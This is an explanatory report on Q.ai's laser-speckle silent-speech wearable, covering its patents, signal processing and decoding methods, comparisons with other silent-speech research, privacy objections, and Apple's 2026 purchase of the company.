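The provisional application is older than the company, which dates from 2022. Maizels had probably left Apple by August 2021, because he had good reason to leave before filing. Employers usually own the inventions that their staff make in the course of their work, and Apple makes headphones and phones.

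The May 2022 application led to the European patent *Detection of Silent Speech* (Maizels, Barliya and colleagues, 2026), which also names Wexler and Giora Kornblau as inventors. The July application, *Deciphering of detected silent speech* (Kornblau, Wexler and colleagues), names the same four inventors and Doron Gazit.

Patent Leaderboard's *Avi Barliya* dates the first American grant to 20 February 2024. The patent's title begins "Determining speech from facial skin movements". Hearing Health Matters, a website for hearing specialists, included it in a round-up of that month's patents, almost two years before Apple bought Q.ai. The writers said they had to look up "silent speech" on Google.

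By June 2025 Q.ai had at least 18 American patents. According to Trea's list of Wexler's patents, the US patent office also published 14 of the company's applications between 23 January and 10 April 2025. This may explain why reporters settled on that year. One of the applications Q.ai filed in 2025, *Silent speech detection with audio feedback* (2025), refers readers to the May 2022 application for details of the sensor.

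The European patent shows most clearly what was new. In European claims, the phrase "characterised in that" usually separates the known part of an invention from the inventors' contribution. Here, the known part is a device worn on the ear that senses light reflected from the face and turns it into speech. The contribution of Maizels and colleagues is to shine laser light on the face and sense the secondary speckle that comes back.

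Q.ai's patents also describe two earlier inventions with similar aims. One detects silently articulated words through electrodes on the skin. The other, Apple's, recognises a wearer's commands by self-mixing interferometry, in which light reflected from the skin re-enters the laser and changes its output. Apple's application appeared in 2020, so the company was interested in using lasers to read faces before Q.ai existed.

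### Speckle from the skin

Secondary speckle, the pattern that the lit skin itself forms, reveals tiny movements because the skin's bumps act together as a very sensitive lever.

Suppose that a laser lights a spot of width L on the cheek, and that a muscle tilts this patch of skin by a small angle α. The reflected light turns through twice that angle, as it would from a mirror. On a sensor at distance z, the speckle therefore slides sideways by about 2αz. The grains there are about λz/L wide, where λ is the wavelength, so the pattern moves by

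number of grains = 2αz ÷ (λz/L) = 2αL/λ

The distance to the sensor cancels out. The pattern moves by one whole grain when αL, the height by which one edge of the spot rises above the other, equals half a wavelength. For green light with a wavelength of 532 nanometres, that is 266 nanometres, about a three-hundredth of the thickness of a hair.

Skin also stretches and wrinkles, which changes the grains themselves as well as their position. A program can detect from these changes that the skin has moved, but they don't directly show which muscle moved it.

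PrimeSense used speckle in almost the opposite way. In the 2005 patent, Zalevsky and colleagues specify "primary speckles", which the device projects onto an object, not secondary speckle. They needed a pattern that stayed the same, whereas Q.ai's device detects changes in the pattern from one moment to the next and does not have to measure the distance to the cheek. Kinect, whose smallest depth step was 11 millimetres at 2 metres, could detect a dropped jaw but not a twitch beneath the skin.

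### Speech and heartbeats at 100 metres

The two companies' optics both draw on the work of Zeev Zalevsky and Javier Garcia, who shared the 2005 PrimeSense patent with Maizels and Shpunt. Soon afterwards, Zalevsky and Garcia turned to the secondary speckle that PrimeSense had tried to suppress. In July 2008 they applied for an American patent on using it, *Motion Detection System and Method* (2010).

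In a sharp picture of a laser-lit surface, the speckle changes irregularly as the surface moves. The inventors' main discovery was that when the camera focuses well in front of the surface or behind it, the grains largely keep their arrangement and slide together as the surface tilts. A program can then find how far the pattern has moved between two pictures, much as PrimeSense's program matched patches of dots. Moving the surface sideways or towards the camera has much less effect, so the inventors assumed that all the motion was tilt, and still recovered recognisable speech in most cases.

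Laser Focus World's *Laser-Speckle Imaging* (2010) describes the experiments that Zalevsky, Garcia and colleagues published in November 2009. They shone a green laser at a person or an object and filmed the speckle through a zoom lens or a telescope. The camera recorded 64 by 64 pixels at 2,480 frames a second. They ran the outdoor tests at midday in summer, when warm, turbulent air disturbs a laser beam.

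| Target | Distance | Signal recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Spot on the face | 100 m, across a noisy building site | Speech |
| Mobile phone | 60 m | Sound from the phone |
| Side of the neck | 60 m | Heartbeat |
| Back of the head | 30 m | Speech |
| Forehead, with an infrared laser indoors | 3 m | Speech |

The researchers called the heartbeat signal an "optical cardiogram" and found that its shape differed from person to person.

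All the speakers in these tests used their voices. A voice makes the skin and bones of the head vibrate, and the sideways movement of the speckle traces that vibration. Playing the trace through a loudspeaker reproduces the sound, so the researchers did not need a program that recognised words. The camera has to take at least two pictures for each cycle of the highest frequency it records. At 2,480 pictures a second, it can record frequencies up to 1,240 hertz, which is enough for the main features of vowels but not for the hiss of an "s". In the earlier patent application, the inventors used 10,000 samples a second.

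Silent speech produces no such vibration, because the vocal cords do not move. The lips, jaw and cheeks still move to form the words, and most of this movement is far slower than a sound wave. Q.ai's inventors could therefore use fewer than 200 pictures a second, and they mention a range of 60 to 140. Even 140 pictures a second can capture vibrations only up to 70 hertz, which is below the pitch of nearly every adult voice. The signal therefore no longer contains any sound to play back, and a program has to work out the words from the movements.

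Zalevsky is the first-named inventor on 12 of the 54 American patents and applications cited in *Facial movements wake up wearable*, which supports this lineage. In the European patent, Maizels and colleagues also describe how investigators measured blood pulse pressure from the speckle on skin, and their wording is close to the abstract of *Remote estimation of blood pulse pressure via temporal tracking of reflected secondary speckles pattern* (2010).

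Neither Zalevsky nor Garcia is an inventor on Q.ai's two 2022 applications. But Maizels had worked with both on the PrimeSense patent and probably knew about their later work. That work is the most likely source of the optical method, though the idea of combining the face with sound may have come from Wexler's work at OrCam.

### The device on the ear

The device in *Facial movements wake up wearable* looks like a clip-on headphone. A clip hooks over the ear and holds an earphone in place. A short arm extends forward from the clip and carries an optical sensing head where a headset would have its microphone. The sensing head shines several laser beams onto the cheek in an array of spots, and a nearby sensor records the speckle from each spot.

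The sensing head stays at least 5 millimetres from the skin, and the inventors also mention distances of 1 or 2 centimetres. The spots cover at least 1 square centimetre, preferably more than 4, so that the device can follow several parts of the facial muscles.

From so close, the sensor needs a wide view, and the inventors ask for an angle of at least 60 degrees. A view with an angle θ covers a circle 2h × tan(θ/2) wide at a distance h. With 60 degrees at 1 centimetre, the circle is 11.5 millimetres across and has an area of just over 1 square centimetre. The area is 4.2 square centimetres at 2 centimetres, but only about a quarter of a square centimetre at the minimum distance of 5 millimetres, so a head that close would need a wider angle or several sensors.

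The inventors also describe fitting the sensing head into the stem of a wireless earphone "such as AirPods", where it is farther from the skin and has a narrower view. Apple, which makes AirPods, bought the company more than three years later. Another version attaches the sensing head to a pair of glasses, with extra optical heads to follow the eyes. The glasses also have electrodes at the nose and temples for electromyography (EMG), which records the electrical activity of muscles. A phone could contain the sensor too, but the user would have to hold it near the face.

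A laser and a fast camera would soon drain a small battery, so the device spends most of its time in an idle mode, taking 20 pictures a second. When it detects a movement that suggests speech, it switches to between 100 and 200 pictures a second. If the wearer mouths words for five minutes in every hour and the device takes 200 pictures a second during that time, it takes 126,000 pictures an hour instead of the 720,000 it would take at a constant 200 a second. If each picture uses the same amount of energy, this cuts the energy for taking pictures by more than four-fifths.

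This automatic switch is the main claim of *Facial movements wake up wearable*. The signal can be a slightly open mouth, a blink or a set movement of the tongue, and the wearer can also press a button or use a phone app. The device could react before the first word, because facial muscles start to move before any sound. At 20 pictures a second, though, up to 50 milliseconds may pass before the next picture, and the start of a quick word could fall in that gap.

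### From a picture to a single number

In one example the inventors give, a camera takes 500 pictures a second, each of about 1.5 million pixels. Each exposure lasts 1/4,000 of a second, so short that ordinary daylight on the skin hardly registers. The picture is nearly black, with a few bright spots where the laser beams land.

A program chooses which spots to analyse from a list of places on the face, such as the chin, the middle of the jaw and the cheek above the mouth. Training has put the most useful places first, judged by the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, omitted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. A device with little computing power can therefore analyse only the first few places and lose as little accuracy as possible.

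Next, the program crops the image to the area around each chosen spot, which contains about 18,000 pixels. It then keeps only the middle of the spot, out to a third of the radius. This is a ninth of the area, or about 2,000 pixels. After setting the darkest pixels to black to remove noise, the program calculates the average brightness, a single number for the whole spot.

| Stage | Values per picture | Values per second |
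|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 1,500,000 | 750 million |
| Area around the spot | 18,000 | 9 million |
| Middle of the spot | 2,000 | 1 million |
| Average brightness | 1 | 500 |

The reduction is 1.5 million to one. Following six spots would give 3,000 values a second, 250,000 times fewer than in the full pictures. At one byte per pixel, the full pictures would amount to 6 gigabits a second, thousands of times more than Bluetooth can carry. The inventors suggest doing the reduction in or next to the camera chip, so the device never has to move the full pictures around.

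The average brightness in the middle of the spot discards the positions of the grains, but it can still reveal movement because the number of grains there is limited. If each grain covered 16 pixels, there would be about 125. The brightness of ideal speckle varies from grain to grain by as much as its average, so the average of 125 grains typically varies by 1/√125, or 9 per cent, when the skin moves enough to produce a new pattern. A camera can easily measure that, and the changes over time form a wavy line for each place on the face. The inventors also mention tracking particular patterns in the speckle, which would preserve more information but require more computing.

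The example probably describes laboratory equipment rather than the device on the ear. Its exposure time is for a green laser, and few people would want visible green dots on their faces in public. The places it lists range from the chin to the back of the cheek, too far apart for a sensor that covers a few square centimetres. Its rate of 500 pictures a second is also well above the 100 to 200 that the inventors claim for the wearable version.

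### From numbers to words

A program cuts each wavy line into overlapping windows 27 milliseconds long, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds. It also splits the signal into a slow part and a fast part. It calculates 14 features from each window.

| Part of the signal | Features |
|---|---|
| Slow | Average value; average of the squares |
| Fast | Average size, ignoring plus and minus signs; average of the squares; how often the signal crosses zero |
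| Whole | Strength at nine frequencies |

For example, if the fast part of a window had the values 2, −1, −3 and 1, its average size would be 1.75, the average of the squares would be 3.75, and the signal would cross zero twice. These numbers describe how strongly and abruptly the skin moved during those few hundredths of a second.

The nine frequencies come from a Fourier transform, a calculation that separates a signal into regular waves, performed on 16 values at a time. This does not quite fit the rest of the example, because a window contains only 13 or 14 values at 500 pictures a second and two or three at 100. The method suits a signal with about 600 values a second, at which 16 values span 27 milliseconds. It closely resembles a method that the computer scientists David Gaddy and Dan Klein published in 2020 for reading silent speech with EMG, so the inventors probably borrowed it.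 At the wearable's lower speeds, Q.ai would have needed longer windows or different features.

The features then go to a neural network with two parts. The first, the encoder, condenses them into a list of numbers that represents the whole phrase. It begins by merging neighbouring windows, which shortens the sequence. Three further layers process the sequence forwards and backwards, because the movement for one sound depends on the sounds on either side. For example, people round their lips for the "oo" in "stew" while still saying the "s".

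The second part, the decoder, starts from this list and produces words one at a time. To choose each word, it uses the encoder's result and the word before. During training, a program adjusts the network's coefficients, θ, to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the sequence of features, yᵢ is the correct word at position i, and P is the probability that the network assigns to that word given x and all the correct words before it. Suppose that someone mouths "lights off now" and the network assigns the three correct words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The probability of the whole phrase is their product, 0.36, and training adjusts the network to raise it. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities has the same effect as multiplying them and is easier for a computer. In everyday use, the decoder relies on its own earlier predictions instead of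 the correct words, so one wrong word can lead to another.

A network that reads backwards has to wait for the end of a phrase. That delay is acceptable for dictating a message but awkward in a conversation, and the inventors do not explain how to avoid it. By 2022, most speech researchers had moved from this kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Q.ai may have done the same in the three and a half years between the application and the sale.

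For simpler tasks, the inventors propose a network that keeps the encoder but replaces the decoder with a single layer. The network gives a probability to every word or phrase in a fixed list and picks the most likely one. This would be enough for a device that only had to recognize commands such as "pause" and "next".

### Training data and calibration

The inventors say they gathered several thousand examples for recognising words from a fixed list, and several thousand hours of recordings for transcribing free speech. The speakers varied in age, sex, ethnicity and physical disability. A program then made more examples artificially by deleting short stretches of the signal or some of its frequencies, cutting off its peaks, adding random noise, and speeding it up or slowing it down.

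Thousands of hours of recordings would be a lot for such a young company. The figure appears in the July 2022 application, filed around the time of Q.ai's first investment, when the founders had only a rough prototype to show Shochat. Ten people, each wearing a device for six hours a day, would need 50 working days to record 3,000 hours. That is feasible, and under American patent guidance, applicants should use the past tense only for work they have actually done. But the inventors don't give the number of speakers or an exact total.

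The patents also report no word error rate or other measure of accuracy, though they state that it is possible to "reconstruct reliably" the words a person forms.

A network trained on many people still has to adjust to each new face, and the device does this while its owner talks normally. A microphone records the voice while the laser records the cheek's movements. Ordinary speech recognition turns the voice into text, so the device can match the words to the movements. This avoids a long training session, and the inventors expect the device to be ready within minutes. The microphone can also help with fitting, because the device can prompt the wearer to shift the sensing head if the movements and the sound do not match well.

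This method relies on people moving their faces in much the same way when they speak aloud and when they mouth words, which is only partly true. Speaking aloud adds vibrations, and people may exaggerate their lip movements when they can't hear themselves. For people who cannot speak but have intact nerves and muscles, the inventors suggest starting from a network trained on other speakers.

The recordings may leave the owner's device. In the system the inventors describe, devices send training data to a server, which calculates new coefficients and returns them to the owner's phone. Face ID, by contrast, keeps its stored face data on the phone.

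### Narrowing down the words

Some words move the skin in almost the same way, and more training cannot add information that the movements lack. The inventors therefore reduce the number of possible answers. If a music app accepts only 20 commands, the program can ignore every other word that resembles one of them. For free speech, it can learn which words the user says and how often. *Speech Transcription from Facial Skin Movements* (2023), another Q.ai patent application, claims a personal dictionary of this kind.

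During a call, the program can also use speech recognition on the other person's voice to identify the subject of the conversation. If a friend has just asked "Which town are you from?", the program can choose "town" over "down", even if the two words look the same on the cheek.

Sometimes the deciding clue comes only at the end of a sentence, and waiting for it would hold up a live call. The inventors' solution is to send the uncertainty on to the listener. In their example, the user mouths "justice", and the program gives that word a probability of 50 per cent, "practice" 30 per cent and "lattice" 20 per cent. The synthesiser makes a recording of all three, stretches or shortens them to the same length, and adds them together in those proportions:

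output = 0.5 × justice + 0.3 × practice + 0.2 × lattice

Each word here stands for the height of its sound wave at one instant. If the heights are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.1, and their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the output is 0.30 − 0.06 + 0.02, or 0.26. The calculation repeats thousands of times a second until the word ends. The listener hears the blend and may understand it once the rest of the sentence arrives, as people often do with a half-heard word.

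The example suits the method because all three words end in the same sound. Once their lengths are adjusted, the endings roughly line up and reinforce one another, and only the beginnings blur. Words with less in common would sound more like three people talking at once. The inventors also suggest mixing single sounds instead of whole words, so that uncertainty between "down" and "town" affects only the first consonant. They report no test of whether listeners can understand either kind of mixture.

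### Calls in noisy places and hearing oneself

The same sensor can help when the wearer is speaking aloud. A microphone in a café picks up the wearer, the people at the next table and the coffee machine, and these sounds can be hard for software to separate. The laser responds to movements of the wearer's face, which are hardly affected by noise in the room. *Facial movements wake up wearable* proposes using the words decoded from the face to remove background sound from the voice recording, but does not describe the steps. A simple version could mute the microphone whenever the cheek is still. A more advanced one could keep only the sounds that match the decoded words.

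Q.ai pursued the idea further, and in January 2025 it received a patent titled "Wearable for suppressing sound other than a wearer's voice". Cleaning up a call is easier than reading silent speech, because the microphone already picks up most of the information and facial movements are needed only to help sort it. The patent fits Apple's statement that Q.ai had worked on improving audio in difficult surroundings.

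People who talk aloud hear themselves, but someone mouthing words hears nothing and can't tell whether the device has decoded them correctly. The patent application *Silent speech detection with audio feedback* therefore describes an earphone that plays the decoded words back to the wearer within 100 milliseconds, and in one version within 25. A rougher voice is good enough for this playback, while the phone prepares a clearer one for the person at the other end.

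Even 100 milliseconds leaves little time. If Q.ai still used 27-millisecond windows, collecting one would take more than a quarter of that time, before the network began processing it. The 25-millisecond version would have to play the sound before the first window was complete.

The application also suggests that fitting everything into an earbud was still a problem in January 2025. The inventors have one earbud sense the skin and leave the calculations to the other earbud, the charging case, a phone or a distant server. They expect this to make the sensing earbud smaller, lighter and cooler, and to lengthen its battery life.

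## What other researchers' tests show, and what the method could reveal about a person

Q.ai appears never to have published an accuracy figure. Its patents, its investors' posts and the press reports about its sale contain none. Hamid described a demonstration that "absolutely blows your mind" but did not say how many words the device got right. Tests of other sensors are therefore the best guide to how hard the task is, although none of the tests below used laser speckle.

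### Commands from a short list

The best-known earlier system is AlterEgo, a headset that Arnav Kapur and colleagues developed at MIT. Its electrodes measure small voltages on the skin when nerves activate the speech muscles. In a 2018 test described by MIT News, ten people each spent about 15 minutes adapting the system to themselves, then 90 minutes using it for arithmetic. Q.ai's European patent, *EP 4381475 B1*, cites this electrode system as earlier work.

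EchoSpeech, a pair of glasses from Cornell University, uses sound instead. Small speakers on the frame send inaudible waves towards the face, and microphones pick up echoes that change as the skin moves. Hertz (2023) reports in *Moving Sonar Onto the Body* that EchoSpeech needed only one to six minutes of training data. Srivastava, Winters and colleagues built QuietSync, described in *Whispering Wearables*, which combines electrodes with a motion sensor on a pair of headphones.

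Two systems use electrodes in less conspicuous places than the face. *SilentWear* (Spacone, Frey and colleagues, 2026) puts them in a fabric neckband, and *AESSI* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts them around the ears.

| System | Sensor | People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterEgo | Electrodes on the face | 10 | Arithmetic | About 92% correct |
| EchoSpeech | Ultrasound from glasses | 12 | 31 commands | 4.5% word error rate |
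| QuietSync | Electrodes and motion sensor | 9 | 12 commands | 94.2% correct |
| SilentWear | Electrodes in a neckband | 4 | 8 commands | 77.5% correct |
| AESSI | Electrodes around the ears | 24, of whom 6 took the main test | 25 Mandarin sentences | 92.2% correct |

Earphones can do something similar by sending ultrasound into the ear canal, which changes shape as the jaw moves. One such system, EarCommand, had a word error rate of 10 per cent on 32 commands, according to *A Survey of Earable Technology* (2025). Other researchers have used light, and the glasses in *Silent Speech Eyewear Interface* have infrared distance sensors. Ynetnews was therefore wrong to write that all methods before Q.ai's relied on sensors attached directly to the body.

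These results are far better than chance, which would give one correct answer in 12 for QuietSync and one in 25 for AESSI. But they are weak evidence of how well either system would handle conversation. QuietSync only has to tell each command from 11 others, and a designer can choose commands that feel different in the mouth. Someone dictating a message may use any of several thousand words, many of them nearly alike, such as "pat" and "bat".

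A command also has a clear beginning and end. AESSI's users pressed the space bar and then had three seconds to mouth one sentence, whereas in conversation a program must find the boundaries between words itself. AESSI cannot produce a sentence outside its list of 25. If someone mouthed "my keys are in the car", it would still choose a sentence from the list, perhaps "Please call the doctor".

Errors also add up over a sentence. A program that got each word right 94.2 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get a whole ten-word sentence right only 55 per cent of the time (0.942¹⁰).

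### Open conversation

Much of the research on unrestricted silent speech uses recordings that David Gaddy and Dan Klein released in 2020. The recordings cover about 19 hours of one English speaker with eight electrodes on the face. *Myovox* (Madishetty, 2026) lists the word error rates of successive systems on the silent part of these recordings.

| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Gaddy and Klein, 2020 | 68.0% |
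| Gaddy and Klein, 2021 | 42.2% |
| Gaddy, 2022 | 28.8% |
| MONA LISA, 2024 | 12.2% |

The first two systems produced artificial speech, so their figures measure how well a listener or program could transcribe it. MONA LISA, from Stanford, wrote text directly. It also learned from ordinary speech recordings and used a large language model to correct the result. Progress since then is less clear, because *PhonoBridge* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 24.77 per cent as an improvement on a previous best of 28.27 but leaves MONA LISA out of the comparison.

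A sensor that people might wear has now come close to MONA LISA's figure. In *Synthesizing Ultrasonic Echo Profiles from Text for Open-Vocabulary Silent Speech Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ultrasound glasses like EchoSpeech on 1,000 silently mouthed sentences. They reduced the word error rate from 26.3 per cent to 14.9 per cent, or about one word in seven. They cite a 2021 study by Pandey, Hasan and Arif in which people were as willing to use silent speech with errors in this range as with no errors.

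Their main difficulty was a shortage of recordings, because someone has to wear the device and mouth every sentence. They had fewer than 11 hours of silent speech for training. To get more, they used one program to read film dialogue and subtitles in a copy of the speaker's voice, and another to turn that audio into the echoes the glasses would have recorded. The 104 hours of artificial data lowered the error rate by 2.3 percentage points.

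Knowledge of language helped more. The researchers restricted the program to words from its training sentences and used language models to choose the most plausible sequence, which together removed 5.1 points. However, the list of allowed words contained 4,789 entries, and as many as 242 of the 1,684 different words in the test were not on it. The program could not write those words however clearly the speaker mouthed them. It would also miss an unusual surname that was not on the list.

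Language models also cannot restore what the sensor misses. Madishetty used 31 electrodes on the face of a person speaking aloud and reached a word error rate of 18.5 per cent. Correction by a language model no longer helped beyond that point, because the system misread about a fifth of the speech sounds and the right words were often not among its candidates. The same limit would apply to Q.ai's laser.

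Q.ai's inventors evidently knew the research on EMG. All 14 signal features and the window timing in the application by Kornblau and colleagues match those of Gaddy and Klein's 2020 system. Some of the features go back to a 2006 study by Szu-Chen Jou, Tanja Schultz and colleagues, so Q.ai may have found them elsewhere.

The match suggests that the inventors treated the brightness of a speckle spot like the voltage at an electrode and began with a published method. It doesn't show that brightness contains as much information as voltage, so Gaddy and Klein's error rates can't be taken as Q.ai's. It also doesn't show that Q.ai still used these features when Apple bought it.

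### New faces and shifted sensors

Every result in the previous section on open conversation, from Gaddy and Klein's recordings to the ultrasound glasses, comes from tests on one person at a time. Madishetty warns that such results do not show that a system will work for anyone else. People differ in face shape and in how they form words, so a pattern that means "left" on one person's neck may mean something else on another's.

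Even the same person's signals change when a device moves. SilentWear's 77.5 per cent accuracy came from a program trained on recordings from the same days as the test. When Spacone and colleagues tested it on a day not included in the training, after the wearer had taken the neckband off and put it back on, accuracy fell to 59.3 per cent. An electrode that sits slightly lower lies over a different part of the muscle, so its signal differs from those the program was trained on. Training on less than ten minutes of new recordings restored more than ten percentage points of accuracy.

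AESSI's results show how much personal data matters. Xu and colleagues tested six people on a later day, using recordings from the other participants and a varying number of earlier sessions from the person being tested. Each session took about 40 minutes.

| Earlier sessions from the same person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.4% |
| One | 73.6% |
| Two | 88.6% |
| All available | 92.2% |

Other people's recordings also helped. With one session from the user and none from anyone else, accuracy was only 13.3 per cent. Five of the six people returned at least three weeks after their last recording, and AESSI correctly recognised 245 of their 250 sentences without any new training. Shifted sensors are therefore a manageable problem if the list of sentences is short and the user is patient.

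Laser readings do not vary with how well an electrode touches the skin, but Q.ai's ear clip could still shift. If the sensing head were 8 centimetres in front of the ear, turning the clip by 4 degrees would move the head by more than half a centimetre, which is a lot when the spots cover only a few square centimetres of cheek.

Q.ai planned to calibrate the device while its owner talked normally. Le, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this approach in *Comparison of sEMG Encoding Accuracy Across Speech Modes*. They recorded 24 people saying 50 sentences aloud and mouthing them, and found that the movements of the lips, jaw and tongue predicted the muscles' electrical signals about equally well either way. Silent speech is still harder to decode, however. MONA LISA's word error rate was 3.7 per cent for speech aloud, less than a third of its rate for silent speech. One reason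 is that people articulate differently when they can't hear themselves, which *Silent Speech Interfaces in the Era of Large Language Models* calls the "Silent Lombard Effect".

### Mouthed words, hidden muscle activity and thought

Reports about silent speech often fail to distinguish between mouthing a word visibly, tensing the speech muscles too slightly for others to notice, and only imagining saying the word.

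AlterEgo detects slight muscle tensing. According to MIT Technology Licensing Office's *Wearable Non-Invasive Silent Speech Interface*, it can pick up words without visible movement. The wearer still has to articulate the words internally, which activates the muscles. Le and colleagues also recorded participants trying to speak without voice and with the mouth and throat closed off. The muscle signals were weaker than for mouthed words but still followed the expected movements better than chance. The researchers did not try to turn these signals into text.

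In practice, slight tensing and imagined speech, which many researchers call inner speech, are not clearly separate. *An Approach to Simultaneous Acquisition of Real-Time MRI Video* (2026) reports that a person in an MRI scanner still made small movements of the speech organs while imagining speech, despite being told to suppress them. *An EMG study of the lip muscles during covert auditory verbal hallucinations* (2014) likewise found a subtle increase in lip-muscle activity during inner speech. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) recommends monitoring the muscles in experiments on imagined speech, because some participants may be mouthing the words.

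Brain implants can decode imagined speech. Stanford Medicine (2025) described a study of inner speech in people with paralysis who had such implants. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) reports that the system could decode imagined sentences from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but that whether this is possible without surgery is still an open question.

Claims that Q.ai could read thoughts go well beyond this evidence. The investment memo that Hamid published describes "directly capturing and interpreting our thoughts", and Ynetnews wrote that Apple's customers might control devices "possibly even through thought". Privacy Guides' *Apple Acquires Q.ai Startup for "Silent" Voice Input* more accurately says that users still have to mouth the words.

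The strongest argument for the larger claim is that imagined speech leaves traces in the muscles and that speckle reveals extremely small movements. But the MRI and lip-muscle studies detected muscle activity without recovering any words from it. A Q.ai patent of November 2024, "Threshold facial micromovement intensity triggers interpretation", gives another reason to doubt the claim. In the design it covers, the device interprets only movements above a set strength, and imagined speech would be most likely to produce weaker ones.

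*Remote photonic detection of human senses using secondary speckle patterns* reports that a laser pointed at the temple could show whether a person was smelling, tasting or hearing something, by picking up tiny vibrations from blood flow. The paper also proposes monitoring brain activity "on a large scale". Detecting that someone is hearing something is still very far from knowing what they think about it.

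### Identity, intention and emotion

Q.ai's patents cover much more than speech. Trea's list of Wexler's patents includes "Using facial skin micromovements to identify a user", granted in February 2025. A device would compare the wearer's skin movements with stored examples and, for instance, answer questions about a private calendar only if they matched. Face ID mainly uses the shape of a face, whereas this method uses its movement. A patent from October 2024 applies the idea to "continuous authentication", in which the device keeps checking during a transaction that the same person is wearing it.

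*Recognizing Hidden-in-the-Ear Private Key for Reliable Silent Speech Interface Using Multi-Task Learning* (2025) describes earbuds that use ultrasound and a microphone both to recognise silent speech and to check who is wearing them. They recognised 67.3 per cent of silently spoken words. They would be a poor replacement for a passcode, however, since for two participants they almost never accepted the rightful user. This was probably because the earbuds sat differently from one session to the next.

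Two patents from late 2024, both titled "Interpreting words prior to vocalization", describe a device that would recognise a word from the first movements of the face and could begin translating it before the person said it aloud. In *Facial movements wake up wearable*, the output can also include words that the wearer says aloud afterwards.

The laser would have only a short head start, from when the skin moves to when the voice starts. Electrical activity in a muscle begins about 60 milliseconds before the movement, according to *Silent Speech Interfaces in the Era of Large Language Models*, but a laser detects only the movement. Calling what it detects an "intention to speak" is reasonable if that means the mouth is getting ready, but the device could not detect a plan to speak before the face moves.

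Other patent applications concern the wearer's state of mind and health. One, published in January 2025, is about "extracting reactions to content". Another describes a system that would estimate how engaged a person is and change how a device presents something to them, which could mean holding back a message while they concentrate. A third describes comparing the muscles' current activity with an earlier baseline and reporting any change, which might help reveal a neurological illness. *Apple’s $2B Bet to Skin Read*, a blog post by the captioning company Ava, says the patents suggest the technology can assess emotional states, heart rate and breathing.

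The evidence for heart rate and breathing is much better than the evidence for emotion. Each heartbeat moves the skin directly. *Analysis of swallowing in infants and adults using speckle pattern analysis* (Shahmoon, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) lists pulse pressure, heartbeat and breath among the things speckle can measure. Its co-author Zeev Zalevsky helped invent the method, but the physical explanation is simple and the measurement is easy to check against a chest strap.

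To estimate an emotion, a program also has to infer what the person feels from what the face does. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and found that people often don't scowl when they are angry, and often scowl when they are not, for example while concentrating. A more sensitive sensor doesn't solve this problem, because measuring a scowl more precisely still doesn't show whether the person is angry.

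Ava asks whether such headphones would be a portable "lie detector". A polygraph records heart rate and breathing, among other signals, but these also change with fear, excitement or climbing stairs. The more realistic danger is that an employer or insurer might trust the result anyway.

### Privacy objections and replies

Someone who buys headphones to dictate messages agrees to have their words decoded. The same laser signal could also show their pulse, or a remark they began to mouth and decided not to make. Permission for dictation does not obviously extend to either. To prevent unintended decoding, the system in the Stanford study started only when participants silently thought of the phrase "Chitty Chitty Bang Bang", which it recognised more than 98 per cent of the time, according to Newton. Q.ai's wearable could require a button press, but its patented method for automatic activation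 relies on monitoring the face all the time.

Bystanders have less to fear from a laser aimed at the wearer's own cheek than from a camera on glasses. The person at the other end of a call is more exposed, because Q.ai's inventors proposed using speech recognition on that person's voice to help decode the wearer's words. Speech can also be sensed remotely. *Lip-Siri* (2026) describes reading silent lip movements with Wi-Fi signals, without contact and even through a mask, and Zalevsky and Garcia recovered speech from a face 100 metres away. Nothing in Q.ai's patents on wearables requires such range, but a rule limited to wearable devices would not cover remote sensing.

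Existing law covers some of these uses. The European Union's data protection regulation specially protects biometric data used to identify someone, and its definition includes behaviour as well as anatomy, so data from Q.ai's identity checks would probably qualify. Illinois requires written consent for collecting biometric identifiers, but its law lists specific kinds, such as fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry, and a court would have to decide whether a record of skin movement is one of them. Since February 2025, the EU has also banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes, but that ban would not apply to headphones that estimate their owner's mood at home.

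The usual technical safeguard is to keep the data on the device. EchoSpeech processes it on the user's phone, and SilentWear processes it in the neckband, which can run for 27 hours on a small battery. But SilentWear's network recognises only eight commands and has about 15,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One of the language models that Liu and colleagues used for open-vocabulary recognition has about 4 billion parameters. A modern phone can run a model of that size, but an earbud can't.

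Privacy Guides could not tell whether Q.ai's processing would happen locally or in the cloud, but noted that Face ID works entirely on the device. Ava expects Apple to argue that its "Private Cloud Compute" system keeps biometric data from ever leaving the device, but that system sends data to Apple's servers, under strict limits on access and storage. In any case, local processing only limits who receives the raw data. An app can still act on a result it gets from the headphones, such as that its user is bored.

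The strongest argument for developing the technology is its value to people who cannot speak. People whose voice box has been removed in a total laryngectomy can usually still mouth words. *Cross-Modal Masking for Robust Silent Speech Synthesis Using sEMG and Lipreading* (2026) uses recordings of Spanish speakers, some of whom have had this operation. Q.ai applied for a patent on "correcting speech impairment" with a device that would learn how one person's face moves for each word and produce a clearer version of the word.

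Çelebi (2025) suggests that AlterEgo could also help people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) or multiple sclerosis. The benefit may be temporary for people with ALS, because the disease gradually weakens the facial muscles that both AlterEgo and Q.ai's laser depend on. Most of the accuracy figures come from people without speech impairments. Xu and colleagues hope AESSI will help people whose speech is impaired after a stroke, but have so far tested it only on healthy volunteers.

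## 2026: The second sale to Apple and what followed

On 29 January 2026, Apple confirmed that it had bought Q.ai but did not disclose the price or its plans for the technology (Nellis, 2026, *Apple acquires Israeli audio AI startup Q.ai*, Reuters). Apple said only that Q.ai had worked on using machine learning to help devices understand whispers and to improve sound in difficult surroundings.

Johny Srouji, Apple's head of hardware technologies, praised Q.ai's "new and creative ways to use imaging and machine learning". He said he was thrilled to acquire the company "with Aviad at the helm". Maizels said he looked forward to "realizing the full potential of what we've created", which implies that the work was unfinished.

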